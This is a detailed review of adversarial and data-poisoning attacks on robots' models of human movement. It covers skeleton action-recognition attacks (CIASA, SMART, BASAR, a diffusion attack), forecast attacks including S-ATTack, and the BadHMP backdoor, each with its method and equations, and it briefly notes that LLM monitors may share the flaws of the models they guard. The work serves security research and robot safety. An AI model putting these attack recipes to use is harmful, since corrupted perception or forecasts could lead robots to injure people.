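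Earlier detectors had similar trouble, even with depth cameras. Mohsen and Safa cite two that scored about 0.90 and 0.91 on AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a person who wants to interact a higher score than one who does not. A detector that scores 0.90 ranks one such pair in ten incorrectly. Mohsen and Safa's best detector scored 0.951 on the library and corridor recordings and 0.957 on the unseen cafeteria scenes. The teams used different data, so the gap may not reflect better detection.

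Mohsen and Safa also tested the best detector live on the MIRA robot head, with eight people in uncontrolled surroundings such as a restaurant. Participants approached or walked past as they liked, and the detector was scored against their stated intentions. It detected all 15 cases in which a participant wanted to interact, but also responded in three of the 17 cases in which a participant did not, for an overall accuracy of 91 per cent.

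The robot's errors would matter more in a shopping centre, where few people want to interact with it. Mohsen and Safa cite field studies in which about 3.6 per cent of people engaged with the robot, or 36 out of every 1,000 visitors. At the error rate from the live trials, the robot would greet all 36, along with about 170 of the 964 who did not want to interact, so more than four greetings in five would be mistakes. The error rate is uncertain because there were only seventeen trials, and a 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 4 to 43 per cent. But even at 4 per cent, about half of the greetings would go to the wrong people.

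A mistaken greeting is harmless, but robots have injured people with no attacker reported. The known cases are not misreadings of intent. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) records that a humanoid hurt an engineer during a motion-imitation test. Xu told Qiao that an out-of-control robot had injured a colleague's foot, and that a four-legged robot had slammed into children at a Beijing conference. Given these cases, a developer could reasonably spend the next month on reliability before worrying about perturbations.

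But chance errors are not aimed at the worst outcome. Suppose a model with eight possible reactions answers one handshake in ten wrongly, and its mistakes fall evenly on the other seven reactions. It would answer about 1.4 per cent of handshakes with a punch. An attacker with the model's parameters could choose the punch, the victim and the moment. Real mistakes are more likely to confuse movements that resemble each other, so a chance punch in answer to a handshake is probably even rarer.

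Averaging over time also protects a robot better from accidents than from attacks. The MIRA detector's rule requires seven positive frames in a row. If each frame had an independent 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, seven in a row would occur by accident once in ten million tries. The three false alarms in 17 trials show that frames are not independent, but the rule still filters out brief errors. It would do little against a perturbation that pushed every frame in the same direction.

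Chance errors should still take priority on any robot that makes many of them. At an error rate of 1.4 per cent, a robot that shook hands with 1,000 people a day would throw 14 punches, and nobody could put it in a public building. Deliberate attacks become the problem once a robot's ordinary error rate is low enough for it to be sold. Tests on ordinary visitors would have established that rate without sampling the movements an attacker might choose.

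### Protection that does not depend on intent

Functional safety engineers work to keep a machine safe when one of its parts fails. They assume that the intent model will sometimes be wrong and ask how the robot could then hurt someone. The injury is the same whether an attacker, a shadow or a badly labelled recording caused the error. Protection should therefore rest on things the robot can measure without guessing what anyone wants, such as its distance from a person, its speed and the force of any contact. If the arm cannot hit hard enough to injure someone, it matters much less if the model mistakes a handshake for a punch.

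This is the strongest objection, because it would make the dispute over success rates largely irrelevant to whether people get hurt. A working safeguard would cover even attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Some manufacturers already design along these lines. Popular Science mentions reports that Neura Robotics is designing humanoids to collapse if a joint breaks and they can't keep their balance, since a robot that folds up is less likely to crush someone than one that topples. The same article mentions specialised Nvidia chips that would stop a humanoid in unsafe conditions. But those chips would have to interpret the robot's surroundings, so they could have some of the same problem they are meant to solve.

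A safeguard has to be independent of whatever it guards. Qu's team unlocked movements that Unitree had disabled on a cheaper robot, which suggests that a software limit offers little protection once an attacker controls the software. Gong and colleagues note that monitors built from language models may fall to the same attacks as the model they monitor, and they recommend monitors that fail in different ways.

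However, a robot that shakes hands or lifts a patient cannot keep its distance. Shibata and colleagues trained their humanoid to hug people and link arms with them, so it could not do its job under a rule that stopped it near a person. A limit on force would still help during a handshake, but lifting an adult takes far more force, enough to injure someone if applied in the wrong place. The designer could set a higher limit for lifting, but then the robot has to determine which action the person wants. If it uses the intent model for this, a misleading movement could trigger the higher limit, and the safeguard would again depend on reading people correctly.

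Some harm also involves no dangerous contact. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* that traditional robot safety does not address the new weaknesses of language models. *PROTEA*, a defence from the Binghamton team (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model to check a robot's plans for danger. Gadget describes the kind of plan it should catch, in which a robot puts someone's medicine in a cardboard box and, a few steps later, puts the box in the bin. Every movement could be slow and gentle enough to pass a force limit. The guard that shakes hands with an intruder, in one of the scenes Koren and colleagues imagined, would pass it too.

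A functional-safety engineer could answer that theft and lost medicine are different problems from a broken wrist, and that preventing such injuries would still be very valuable. That seems right, but it doesn't resolve the problem for contact tasks, where robots most need to read people's movements.

### Five questions that divide the two sides

1. Can a misleading movement look natural? If it has to stretch bones or make joints jump, people or simple software checks could catch it.
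2. Can an attacker get that movement through the robot's sensors? If the effect survives only in edited data, the easier digital attacks make it mostly redundant.
3. Does a misreading lead to injury? A wrong label or forecast still has to pass through a planner and a controller before it can hurt anyone.
4. Can developers harden the models against small changes, and can they do it without making the robot worse at understanding ordinary people?
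5. Can independent safeguards prevent injury when the model is wrong, including on tasks where the robot has to touch someone?

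## Whether a misleading movement can look natural

Anyone who checks the data can spot an attack if the skeleton jitters or stretches, and nobody can perform a movement that requires a longer forearm. The handshake attack by Koren and colleagues discouraged jitter but let bones change length. Researchers working on action recognition have spent years adding constraints that keep the altered skeleton looking like a body. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* that these constraints still leave visible noise, and they propose a different kind of search.

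### Moving one elbow by three centimetres

Suppose someone offers a hand with their upper arm, 30 centimetres long, hanging straight down and their forearm, 25 centimetres long, pointing forward. In centimetres from the shoulder (sideways, up, forward), the elbow is at (0, −30, 0) and the wrist is at (0, −30, 25).

An attacker now moves the elbow 3 centimetres forward, to (0, −30, 3), and leaves the wrist alone. The new lengths are:

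$$\text{forearm} = 25 - 3 = 22 \qquad \text{upper arm} = \sqrt{30^2 + 3^2} \approx 30.15$$

Zheng and colleagues limit the relative change in each bone's length, from $B$ to $B'$:

$$\frac{|B' - B|}{B} \le \varepsilon_L$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon_L$ is usually between 0.01 and 0.03, or 1 to 3 per cent. The upper arm has changed by only 0.5 per cent and passes, but the forearm has changed by 12 per cent, four times the loosest tolerance, so the check catches the altered frame.

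The attacker can avoid this by also moving the wrist 3 centimetres forward, which restores the forearm to 25 centimetres. The attacker can instead swing the elbow outward, on a circle around the line from shoulder to wrist. Every point on that circle is 30 centimetres from the shoulder and 25 from the wrist, so the elbow can move 3 centimetres along it, a turn of about nine degrees, without changing the length of either bone.

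The check also needs a reference length. Zheng and colleagues compare each bone with the same bone in the unaltered recording, which the attacker has but the robot does not. A robot could compare the forearm with its own length a moment earlier, but a tracking error of 5 centimetres, the low end of the range cited for the second-generation Kinect, can change the measured length of a 25-centimetre forearm by 20 per cent without any attack. A 3 per cent tolerance would therefore raise constant false alarms, and a tolerance loose enough to avoid them would miss the moved elbow.

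### Keeping bones and joints within limits

In *Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, Liu, Akhtar and Mian (2019) repair bone lengths during the attack itself. Their attack, CIASA, targets ST-GCN, a network that treats the joints as points in a graph and the bones as links between them. After each gradient step, CIASA pulls back any joint that has moved too far and then realigns the skeleton, working outward from a root joint. It slides each joint along the new direction of its bone until the bone has its original length, and shifts every joint further out by the same amount. In the elbow example, this would leave the elbow almost where the attacker put it and push the wrist about 3 centimetres forward.

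A pose can look unnatural even when its bone lengths are correct. When Liu and colleagues attacked only the legs, realignment kept the bone lengths consistent, but the legs still bent unnaturally. They therefore trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell altered skeletons from real ones by the angles between bones, and penalised the attack whenever the discriminator succeeded. Another penalty, on acceleration, smoothed the movement. They judged the improvement from their own pictures and did not test it with viewers.

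Liu and colleagues tested CIASA on NTU RGB+D and on Kinetics, a collection of online videos covering 400 kinds of action. They aimed for the label to which the network gave the lowest probability. When each coordinate could change by at most 0.004, the attack succeeded on 78 to 89 per cent of NTU recordings, depending on how the network had been trained, and on 82.5 per cent of Kinetics recordings. At 0.012 it succeeded on more than 99 per cent of both. They equate 0.02 with a twentieth of the average skeleton's height, so for someone 1.7 metres tall the two limits are roughly 2 and 5 centimetres.

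They also use "imperceptible" in a much looser sense. One version of CIASA changes only the legs and lets the feet move by up to 0.25, which by the same conversion is more than a metre. It made the network label a cheering person as "kicking" with 96.1 per cent confidence. Liu and colleagues concede that the change is noticeable, but call it "semantically" imperceptible because people cheer mainly with their arms and viewers pay less attention to the legs. If the feet really move that far, this guess about viewers is doubtful.

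They used this version to test whether the attack would still work through a camera. They rendered 240 skeleton sequences as computer-generated video and ran a pose estimator on it. ST-GCN then labelled 53.3 per cent of the unaltered sequences correctly and 38.9 per cent of the altered ones. The attack still had some effect, but rendering and pose estimation probably reduced accuracy more than the attack did, since ST-GCN scored 88.3 per cent on the original NTU skeletons.

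Zheng and colleagues put the limits into the optimisation instead of repairing the skeleton after each step. Besides bone lengths, they limit changes in joint angles to between 6 and 12 degrees and changes in joint speed to about 10 per cent. They rewrite each limit as an equation, here for bone length:

$$\max\left\{\frac{|B' - B|}{B} - \varepsilon_L,\; 0\right\} = 0$$

The left side is zero when the bone is within tolerance and positive when it is not. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) then gives each broken limit a penalty weight. With the weights held fixed, an optimiser changes the movement to reduce the attack's loss plus the total penalty. ADMM then raises the weight on every limit that is still broken, and the two steps repeat. Early on, the altered movement breaks the limits badly, so the weights grow and the optimiser's changes begin to repair the skeleton.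 The process settles after about 200 steps.

Zheng and colleagues made a network called 2s-AGCN label a kick as "drinking water" in this way. When any wrong label counted as a success, their attack worked on every NTU recording against both 2s-AGCN and a second network, HCN, except at the strictest setting, where it failed on a few. It changed bone lengths by an average of 1.5 to 2.6 per cent.

It was harder to make the model output a label the attacker had chosen. In one set of NTU tests, the attack succeeded almost every time, but only by changing bone lengths by an average of 3.2 to 3.6 per cent, which is outside the usual tolerance. When Zheng and colleagues enforced the limits more strictly, the changes fell to about 2.2 per cent and the success rate to between 22 and 27 per cent.

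*Adversarial Bone Length Attack on Action Recognition* (Tanaka, Kera and Kawamoto, 2022) takes the opposite approach. As Chang and colleagues describe it, the attack changes only the lengths of bones. If an attacker gave the forearm the same false length in every frame, the arm would not jitter, and a robot that compared each frame with the last would not detect the change. The robot also has no record of a stranger's real proportions to compare against. This only helps someone who edits the data, because a person performing the movement cannot change their bone lengths.

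### Why a small change can look worse than a large one

Zheng and colleagues also ran a standard image attack on HCN, without limits on the body. It changed the skeleton less overall than their own attack did (a distance of 0.278 versus 0.330) but altered bone lengths more than twice as much. The size of a perturbation is therefore a poor guide to how natural the result looks.

Even a tiny jump between frames can be noticeable. If an attacker shifts a hand by 1 centimetre in a single frame of a 30-frame-per-second recording, the hand's acceleration in that frame changes by 18 metres per second squared, nearly twice the acceleration of gravity. A viewer might never notice the same shift if it lasted for the whole movement.

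Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack*, designed an attack called SMART around this fact. Its perceptual loss, which penalises changes that viewers are likely to see, is:

$$L_p = 0.3\left(0.6\,\|q - \hat q\|^2 + 0.4\,\|\ddot q - \ddot{\hat q}\|^2\right) + 0.7\, l_{bl}$$

Here $q$ is the original movement, $\hat q$ is the altered one, the double dots stand for acceleration, and $l_{bl}$ measures changes in bone length. CIASA penalises acceleration itself, which can flatten a jump or a kick. SMART penalises only the difference from the original acceleration, so a fast movement can stay fast.

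Wang and colleagues tested SMART on five networks with NTU and two cleaner datasets, HDM05 and MHAD. On average, it made the networks mislabel 97 to 99 per cent of recordings, depending on the dataset, and assign a randomly chosen target label to 72 to 90 per cent.

The team then showed 41 participants, aged 18 to 37, six-second animations of skeletons from HDM05 and MHAD. In one test, participants chose whether the true label or the network's wrong label better described the movement. They chose the true label 93 per cent of the time. In the other 7 per cent of cases they chose the network's label, so it is debatable whether the network had made a mistake.

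Another test compared SMART with versions that lacked part of the perceptual loss. Participants found the full version the most natural, even though it generally moved the joints further than a version that only kept them close to their original positions.

The strictest test showed two animations side by side. Participants knew that the left one was the original and had to say whether the right one differed. They missed the change in 81.9 per cent of altered movements. Wang and colleagues also ran a comparison on HDM05 that included CIASA and IAA, a general attack on time series. They adjusted both to fool the networks about as often as SMART did.

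| Network attacked | SMART: changes missed | CIASA: changes missed | IAA: changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRNN | 42% | 32% | 37% |
| ST-GCN | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| 2s-AGCN | 81% | 49% | 35% |

Participants found all three attacks hard to see against ST-GCN, the network CIASA was designed for, but spotted more than half of the changes each attack made against HRNN, an older recurrent network. The headline figure of 81.9 per cent does not show this variation, and anyone who calls skeleton attacks imperceptible needs to name the network.

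Wang and colleagues' method of screening participants also has a weakness. They discarded anyone who too often reported a difference between two identical animations. This removes people who answer at random, but it keeps anyone who always answers "no difference", and those answers make every attack look invisible. The HRNN results show that many participants did report differences, so this can't fully explain the scores, but it may have raised them.

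Wang and colleagues left NTU, the field's standard dataset, out of the user studies because its original recordings already jitter. This makes it too noisy for a fair test of whether people can see an attack.

### An attacker who sees only the label

CIASA, SMART and the ADMM attack all need a network's gradients, from either the target or a substitute. Attacks computed on a substitute are unreliable. Perturbations that Wang and colleagues computed on 2s-AGCN fooled three other networks about 98 per cent of the time, but fooled a fourth, MS-G3D, only 3 per cent of the time.

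*Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack called BASAR that needs only the label the network gives. It starts from a recording of another action, which the network already labels differently, and moves it toward the recording the attacker wants to disguise. It goes as far as it can while the label stays wrong, takes a small random step to find a better route, and moves closer again. After each round, it converts the skeleton to joint angles, restores the bone lengths, brings the joints back within human limits, and matches the accelerations to the original. Diao and colleagues allowed up to 500 rounds on HDM05 and 2,000 on NTU when any wrong label would do.

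BASAR succeeded every time, on every network and dataset, because its search starts with a movement that already has a wrong label and keeps the label wrong throughout. How often the final movement obeys the body's limits in every frame is more useful than the success rate.

| Network attacked | HDM05: share within body limits | NTU: share within body limits |
|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 99.6% | 4.7% |
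| FR-Head | 93.2% | 10.8% |
| SGN | 60.5% | 29.0% |
| CTR-GCN | 45.0% | 2.2% |
| MS-G3D | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Diao and colleagues call such movements "rather common", which is true of ST-GCN on HDM05, but against MS-G3D the attack produced about one in 800. On the Kinect recordings in NTU, most altered movements broke the limits whichever network was attacked. Staying within the limits was harder still when the attacker chose the label the network should give, with 57 per cent of movements doing so in the best case and none in the worst.

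Diao and colleagues report that 85 per cent of the movements within body limits looked more natural to viewers than movements outside them. In side-by-side comparisons, BASAR's changes went unnoticed 89.9 per cent of the time, compared with SMART's 80.8 per cent on HDM05. BASAR did worse at making the altered movement still look like the original action, at about 80 per cent, so in perhaps one case in five the attack had partly turned the movement into a different one.

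### Searching among natural movements

Chang and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for staying close to a single recording and following the recogniser's gradient. A recogniser learns to separate labels without learning what a body can do, so its gradient often points toward movements nobody would make. Staying close to the original doesn't help much, because natural movements are sparse and most sequences near a natural kick are that kick plus noise. Chang and colleagues think researchers overlooked this because their datasets were already noisy, and that better pose estimation will make the noise easier to see.

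Their alternative uses a diffusion model. To train one, engineers add noise to recorded movements and teach a network to remove it, so the network learns what natural movement looks like. This one also takes an action label, and removes noise in a way that suits that action. The attack runs as follows:

1. Copy the recording and pick a wrong label at random.
2. Pick a noise level $t$ at random and add that much noise to both the original and the copy, giving $x_t^{src}$ and $x_t^{adv}$.
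3. Run one denoising step on each, with the true label for the original and the wrong label for the copy. Call the results $\mu_t^{src}$ and $\mu_t^{adv}$.
4. Add each result to its noisy version, so that $\kappa_t = \mu_t + x_t$, and change the copy by the difference:

$$x^{adv} \leftarrow x^{adv} + \left(\kappa_t^{adv} - \kappa_t^{src}\right)$$

5. Give the copy to the recogniser. Stop if the label is wrong, and otherwise go back to step 2, up to 2,000 times.

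The diffusion model sets the direction of each change and the recogniser only determines when to stop, so the attacker doesn't need the recogniser's parameters. (The algorithm printed in the paper reverses the stopping rule, presumably by mistake, and continues only while the label is already wrong.)

Chang and colleagues compared their attack with SMART and several standard image attacks. They reasoned that muscles produce smooth movement, so they introduced a measure of jerkiness, called physiological naturalness, which averages the fourth derivative of each joint's position. They also measured how much bone lengths vary between frames, and lower scores are better on both measures.

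| Dataset | Attack | Success | Jerkiness | Bone variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100STYLE | SMART | 34% | 111 | 4.0 |
| 100STYLE | Chang and colleagues | 100% | 16 | 3.1 |
| HDM05 | SMART | 73% | 992 | 35.8 |
| HDM05 | Chang and colleagues | 99.8% | 184 | 30.4 |
| NTU | SMART | 68% | 404 | 36.9 |
| NTU | Chang and colleagues | 100% | 396 | 39.9 |

SMART does much worse here than in its original tests, partly because Chang and colleagues protected the recognisers with a defence that adds random noise to the input. When they adapted SMART to this defence, its success rate against one 100STYLE recogniser rose from 43 to 81 per cent, but the jerkiness of its movements more than tripled. Their own attack succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time on 100STYLE even in a harder test, where it could not query the recogniser until the end. The best of the other attacks, using substitute networks, succeeded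 65 per cent of the time.

The evidence for the new attack is strong on 100STYLE. On average, it produced half as much foot skating (a foot sliding along the ground when it should be planted) as SMART. But against one recogniser, SkateFormer, SMART had steadier bones and less skating.

As printed, the jerkiness formula adds up signed values, so a twitch and its reversal could cancel out, and the total would depend only on the start and end of the movement. The team presumably used magnitudes, since otherwise the scores would barely measure jitter.

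100STYLE contains clean motion-capture recordings of people moving about in 100 different styles. Mistaking one style of walking for another is a much smaller error than mistaking a punch for a handshake. On NTU, which includes punches and handshakes, the new attack hardly improved the quality of the movement. Jerkiness was within 2 per cent of SMART's, bone lengths varied slightly more, and three standard image attacks produced movement statistically closer to real movement. Chang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the recordings, which hides the noise that cruder attacks add. The NTU result is probably more relevant to a robot with a cheap depth camera, where an attacker would gain little from the extra refinement.

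Chang and colleagues also ran a user study. Volunteers saw batches of skeleton movements with the same label, some altered and some not, and picked the ones they thought had been attacked, with no time limit. The researchers report that their attack was the hardest to spot, but they show the result only as a chart and don't state in the text how many people took part. As they describe it, the study did not ask volunteers to name the action. This matters because the method steers each movement toward a different class, so an altered movement could look natural by becoming a natural example of another action.

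### Who would be watching

The participants in these studies watched animated skeletons on a screen. Whether they are the right people to judge how natural a movement looks depends on how the attacker gains access to the system.

If the attacker edits the data, bystanders see an ordinary handshake even if the altered skeleton jitters badly. Only someone who inspects the skeleton data, perhaps after an incident, could notice. Zheng and colleagues ask for imperceptible changes so that this inspector will blame the system and not suspect an attack. An animated skeleton is a fair test of whether the movement would look normal to an inspector. A real inspector would lack the original skeleton for comparison, which helps the attacker, but might have the camera footage, which would show where the skeleton doesn't match the body.

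When a person performs an attack, their bones keep their length and their joints stay within limits automatically, so the attack depends on whether they can make the movement accurately enough. Diao and colleagues call movements within body limits "implementable", but they check only bones and joint angles, not balance, strength or precision. The user studies also didn't show participants a person performing an altered movement. Viewers of a real performer can also see weight distribution, muscle tension and facial expression, so results from stick figures may not apply to real performers.

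What counts as looking natural also depends on the movement. A kick that a network labels "drinking water" still looks like a kick to people, so the attack hides the violence only from the network. A handshake that provokes a punch, however, would look innocent to people. In either case, the performer faces a trade-off that someone editing data does not. Changes of a centimetre or two are hard to see but also hard to perform accurately, while large ones, like the leg movements in CIASA, are easier to copy but easier to notice.

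## Whether forecasts of human movement can be corrupted

A wrong forecast can affect a robot's movement more directly than a wrong label, because a planner uses forecasts to work out where the robot may move. Suppose the planner keeps the robot's arm 15 centimetres from where a worker's hand is forecast to be a moment later. The arm still misses the hand if the forecast is 6 centimetres off, but if it is 20 centimetres off, the arm's route can pass through the hand even when every other part of the robot is working properly.

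The direction of the error also matters, because the arm can move into the person's hand if the forecast puts the hand too far away. The opposite error is mostly a nuisance, since it makes the robot stop or take a detour.

### Moving each joint by a few millimetres

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-constrained Attack against Convolution-based Human Motion Prediction*, describe what they believe is the first attack on motion prediction. It is a white-box attack that replaces the person's past joint positions $X$ with altered positions $X'$:

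$$\max_{X'} \; L_{pred}(f(X'), Y) - \lambda L_{phy}(X, X') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|X' - X\|_\infty \le \varepsilon S_c$$

Here $f$ is the forecasting model and $Y$ is the movement the person really went on to make. The prediction error $L_{pred}$ is the average distance between forecast and real joint positions. The attack makes this as large as it can, minus a penalty for unnatural changes, $L_{phy} = L_{temp} + L_{BL}$, weighted by λ = 0.5:

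$$L_{temp} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\dot X - \dot X'\|_2 + \|\ddot X - \ddot X'\|_2\right) \qquad L_{BL} = BL(X) - BL(X')$$

The temporal loss compares the joints' velocities and accelerations before and after the change. In the bone-length loss, $BL$ is the sum of the lengths of all bones in all frames. As printed, this loss would let a stretched forearm cancel out a shortened shin, and minimising the difference would reward longer bones. The team presumably compared the bones one by one, as their description suggests.

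The factor $S_c$ adapts the budget to the data, because datasets use different units and a fixed limit could be invisible in one and obvious in another. The attack measures changes relative to the shortest side of a box around the moving skeleton. On Human3.6M, a large motion-capture collection of everyday actions, this side averages 329.5. Duan and colleagues give the unit as metres, evidently a mistake for millimetres. At the smallest budget, ε = 0.01, each coordinate can therefore change by about 3.3 millimetres, and a joint can move at most 5.7 millimetres in a straight line.

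The attack targeted four models. LTD treats the skeleton as a graph of linked joints, and TrajectoryCNN is a more conventional convolutional network. History Repeats Itself searches past motion for recurring movements, and Multi-Head TrajectoryCNN both labels the action and forecasts the movement. The data came from Human3.6M, CMU-Mocap (which has more sport) and 3DPW (which was recorded indoors and outdoors). At the smallest budget, the attack raised the forecast error by 22 to 295 per cent, depending on the model, the dataset and how far ahead the model forecast.

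The 295 per cent increase comes from TrajectoryCNN forecasting 160 milliseconds ahead on Human3.6M. Input changes of less than 6 millimetres raised its average joint error from 23.6 to 93.3 millimetres.

| Time ahead | TrajectoryCNN: unattacked | TrajectoryCNN: ε = 0.01 | LTD: unattacked | LTD: ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 10 mm | 40 mm | 12 mm | 36 mm |
| 160 ms | 24 mm | 93 mm | 25 mm | 74 mm |
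| 400 ms | 61 mm | 208 mm | 61 mm | 155 mm |
| 1,000 ms | 111 mm | 234 mm | 114 mm | 211 mm |

Longer forecasts go wrong by more centimetres, although the percentages make short ones look the most fragile. A planner with 15 centimetres of clearance that looked 80 milliseconds ahead would usually have some clearance left. At 400 milliseconds, the average error on both models exceeds the clearance. These are averages over the whole body, so the error for an individual hand could be much larger or smaller.

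Most of the damage comes from altering the latest frames. History Repeats Itself takes in 50 frames, and changing only the last two raised its forecast error 400 milliseconds ahead from 58 to 155 millimetres. Changing the first 16 raised it only to 61. That would help someone editing a live data stream, who cannot alter earlier frames. However, the attack pushes the forecast away from the person's real future movement, which nobody knows during a live encounter, so the attacker would need a stand-in, such as the model's own unaltered forecast.

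The perturbation budget is also much smaller than the noise in many robots' data. Duan and colleagues assume precise motion capture, but the Kinect's tracking error is roughly ten times the largest shift the attack makes at ε = 0.01. The experiments don't show how well a perturbation computed on top of such noise would work, and nobody could perform a pattern of 3-millimetre shifts in front of a camera.

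The physical penalties made the altered movement smoother. On LTD, they cut the average change in acceleration by almost nine-tenths and the change in bone length by more than half. They also weakened the attack, which raised the error at 400 milliseconds from 62 millimetres to 157 with the penalties and 213 without them. Even so, Duan and colleagues concede that the altered skeleton seems to shake when animated.

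Checking the action label would rarely expose the attack. At the smallest attack budget, Multi-Head TrajectoryCNN changed its label for fewer than 4 per cent of the sequences it had labelled correctly before the attack. A robot could therefore recognise that someone is walking but wrongly predict where they will go.

Duan and colleagues warn that a robot arm with a corrupted forecast might swing into a worker, but they did not connect the forecasts to an arm or a planner. Their attack also maximises the size of the error without choosing its direction, so some altered forecasts would presumably make an arm stop early and others would send it towards the worker. The average error doesn't show how many forecasts would have each effect.

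### Making two forecast paths collide

A mobile robot mainly needs to know where people will walk. *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?* (Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues, 2021) introduced S-ATTack, which alters one pedestrian's observed path by up to 20 centimetres at each point. The attack succeeds if the forecasting model then predicts that this pedestrian will come within 20 centimetres of someone else.

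The attack has to choose whom to hit and when. With ten other people in view and 12 future time steps, there are 120 possible collision points. Pulling the pedestrian towards all of them wastes the budget on people who are far away. Always pulling towards the nearest one works better, but the nearest point isn't necessarily the easiest to reach, because the model may react more strongly to some changes than to others. S-ATTack therefore learns a weight $w_{j,t}$ for each person $j$ and time step $t$ while it searches for the perturbation $R$:

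$$\min_{R,W} \; \sum_{j,t} w_{j,t} \tanh(d_{j,t}) + \lambda_r \|R\|_F - \lambda_w \|W\|_F$$

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, and $d_{j,t}$ is the forecast distance between the two people. Because tanh levels off as distance grows, people far away have little effect on the attack. Bringing someone 1 centimetre closer lowers tanh by about 0.008 if they are half a metre away, but by only 0.000002 if they are 5 metres away. The second term keeps the perturbation small. The third favours concentrated weights, so that by the end nearly all the weight is on one person at one moment.

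Saadatnejad and colleagues compared this method with simpler ones on D-Pool, the model that produced the fewest collisions when unattacked.

| Change to the observed path | Forecasts with a collision | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 0 |
| Random noise | 17.6% | 20 cm |
| Pull towards everyone | 44.7% | 18 cm |
| Pull towards the nearest point | 84.8% | 4 cm |
| Learn the collision point | 88.0% | 4 cm |

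Most of the improvement came from aiming at a single point, and learning which point to aim at added only three percentage points. Across all six models tested, S-ATTack raised the share of forecasts with a collision from 7–16 per cent to 59–90 per cent. The average shifts were 3 to 11 centimetres, smaller than the 20-centimetre average error that Saadatnejad and colleagues cite for locating people with leading vision methods.

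The altered paths also transferred to models other than the one the team had attacked, where between 41 and 88 per cent of forecasts contained a collision. They had almost no effect on an older model, which uses a hand-written rule to make pedestrians repel one another but predicts ordinary walking less accurately. At most 1.3 per cent of its forecasts contained a collision.

For a robot, these forecasts would be false alarms. If the robot took the place of one of the two people, it might brake or swerve to avoid a collision that was never going to happen. Someone could use this to delay a delivery robot, but it is less dangerous than a forecast that hides a real collision. The recordings contained only pedestrians, and Saadatnejad and colleagues did not test how a planner would respond.

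S-ATTack does not require the altered path to be smooth, so the team also tried fitting a smooth curve to each path before the model received it. On D-Pool, this reduced the collision rate from 88.0 to 61.6 per cent. When the team adapted the attack to account for the smoothing, the rate rose to 72.0 per cent.

### A fault planted in the training data

Xu, Wang and Chang (2024), in *BadHMP*, corrupt the forecasting model before anyone installs it on a robot. Their attacker supplies some of the training recordings and knows nothing about the model or how its developers will train it. The attack prepares each false recording as follows:

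1. Take a source recording, such as someone walking, and an ordinary recording, such as someone playing soccer.
2. Copy the walker's left-arm movement into the first two seconds of the soccer recording, scaled to fit the player's bones. The rest of the player's body stays as it was.
3. Replace the next second with the walker's whole-body movement, starting from the player's last posture.

A model trained on enough of these recordings learns that this arm movement, the trigger, comes before that particular second of walking. This attack is much more precise than those that alter the input. With 10 per cent of the Human3.6M training data poisoned, LTD's forecast after the trigger was on average 7.1 millimetres from the attacker's chosen movement one second ahead, compared with 168.5 millimetres for a model trained on clean data.

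Without the trigger, the poisoned model's error one second ahead was 121.1 millimetres, compared with 118.3 for the clean model, so an ordinary accuracy test would give developers little reason for suspicion. Poisoning just 2 per cent of the data still brought the triggered forecast within 13.8 millimetres of the target. Xu and colleagues then trained the poisoned model for 30 more rounds on clean recordings. This weakened the trigger's effect without removing it, increasing the forecast's distance from the target from 7.1 to 21.7 millimetres.

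This attacker needs a way to get recordings into the training set, perhaps by publishing a contaminated dataset, and later needs someone to make the arm movement in front of the robot. They don't need the model's parameters or access to the robot's data stream. The movement is at least physically possible, unlike a pattern of 3-millimetre shifts, because a real person made it in the source recording. The attacker also chooses the forecast, and could pick one in which the worker steps away from the robot's arm, which is the dangerous kind of error.

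Xu and colleagues did not test such a performance. They pasted the recorded arm movement into their test data, so they didn't show whether another person's imitation, seen through a noisy depth camera, would trigger the fault. Their poisoned recordings would pass checks on bone length and acceleration, because both closely match the clean recordings. A search for repeated movements might detect them more reliably, because every poisoned recording in the main experiment came from the same source, so a tenth of the training data shared one left-arm movement and one second of walking.

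### Paths that no car could drive

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) object that most attacks on trajectory prediction limit how far each position may move but not how sharply the path accelerates or turns. As with skeletons, a small jump in position can imply a very large acceleration. A simple filter would catch such a path, and no driver could reproduce it.

They tested the objection on 1,024 left turns by 16 people in a driving simulator, using a forecasting model called Trajectron++. When they attacked positions directly, the altered paths had average accelerations above 30 metres per second squared and turning radii under 5 centimetres. An earlier method that used statistics from the dataset to rule out unrealistic driving did no better.

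Schumann and colleagues therefore rebuilt the attack to alter the driver's acceleration $a$ and the curvature of the path $\kappa$, and to compute the positions from them. Speed $v$ and heading $\theta$ change at each step of length $\Delta t$ like this:

$$v(t+1) = v(t) + a(t)\,\Delta t \qquad \theta(t+1) = \theta(t) + v(t)\,\kappa(t)\,\Delta t$$

The attack may change the acceleration by at most 2 metres per second squared, with a similar limit on curvature. A penalty keeps the car within 0.9 metres of its original position, so that it stays in its lane.

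The rebuilt attack also constrains the path after the forecast, requiring that the car can still complete its original manoeuvre. Otherwise, the altered approach could leave a car going too fast to make the left turn its driver intended. The car would then go straight on, and if the model had forecast this, the forecast would be correct.

| What the attack alters | Average forecast error | Average acceleration |
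|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Positions | 4.05 m | 53.4 m/s² |
| Positions, limited by dataset statistics | 3.07 m | 49.4 m/s² |
| Acceleration and curvature | 1.03 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Acceleration and curvature, with the later path constrained | 0.25 m | 0.9 m/s² |

The realistic attack still doubles the ordinary error, but it causes only about a sixteenth as much error as the position attack. Much of the model's apparent weakness therefore came from inputs that could never occur on a road.

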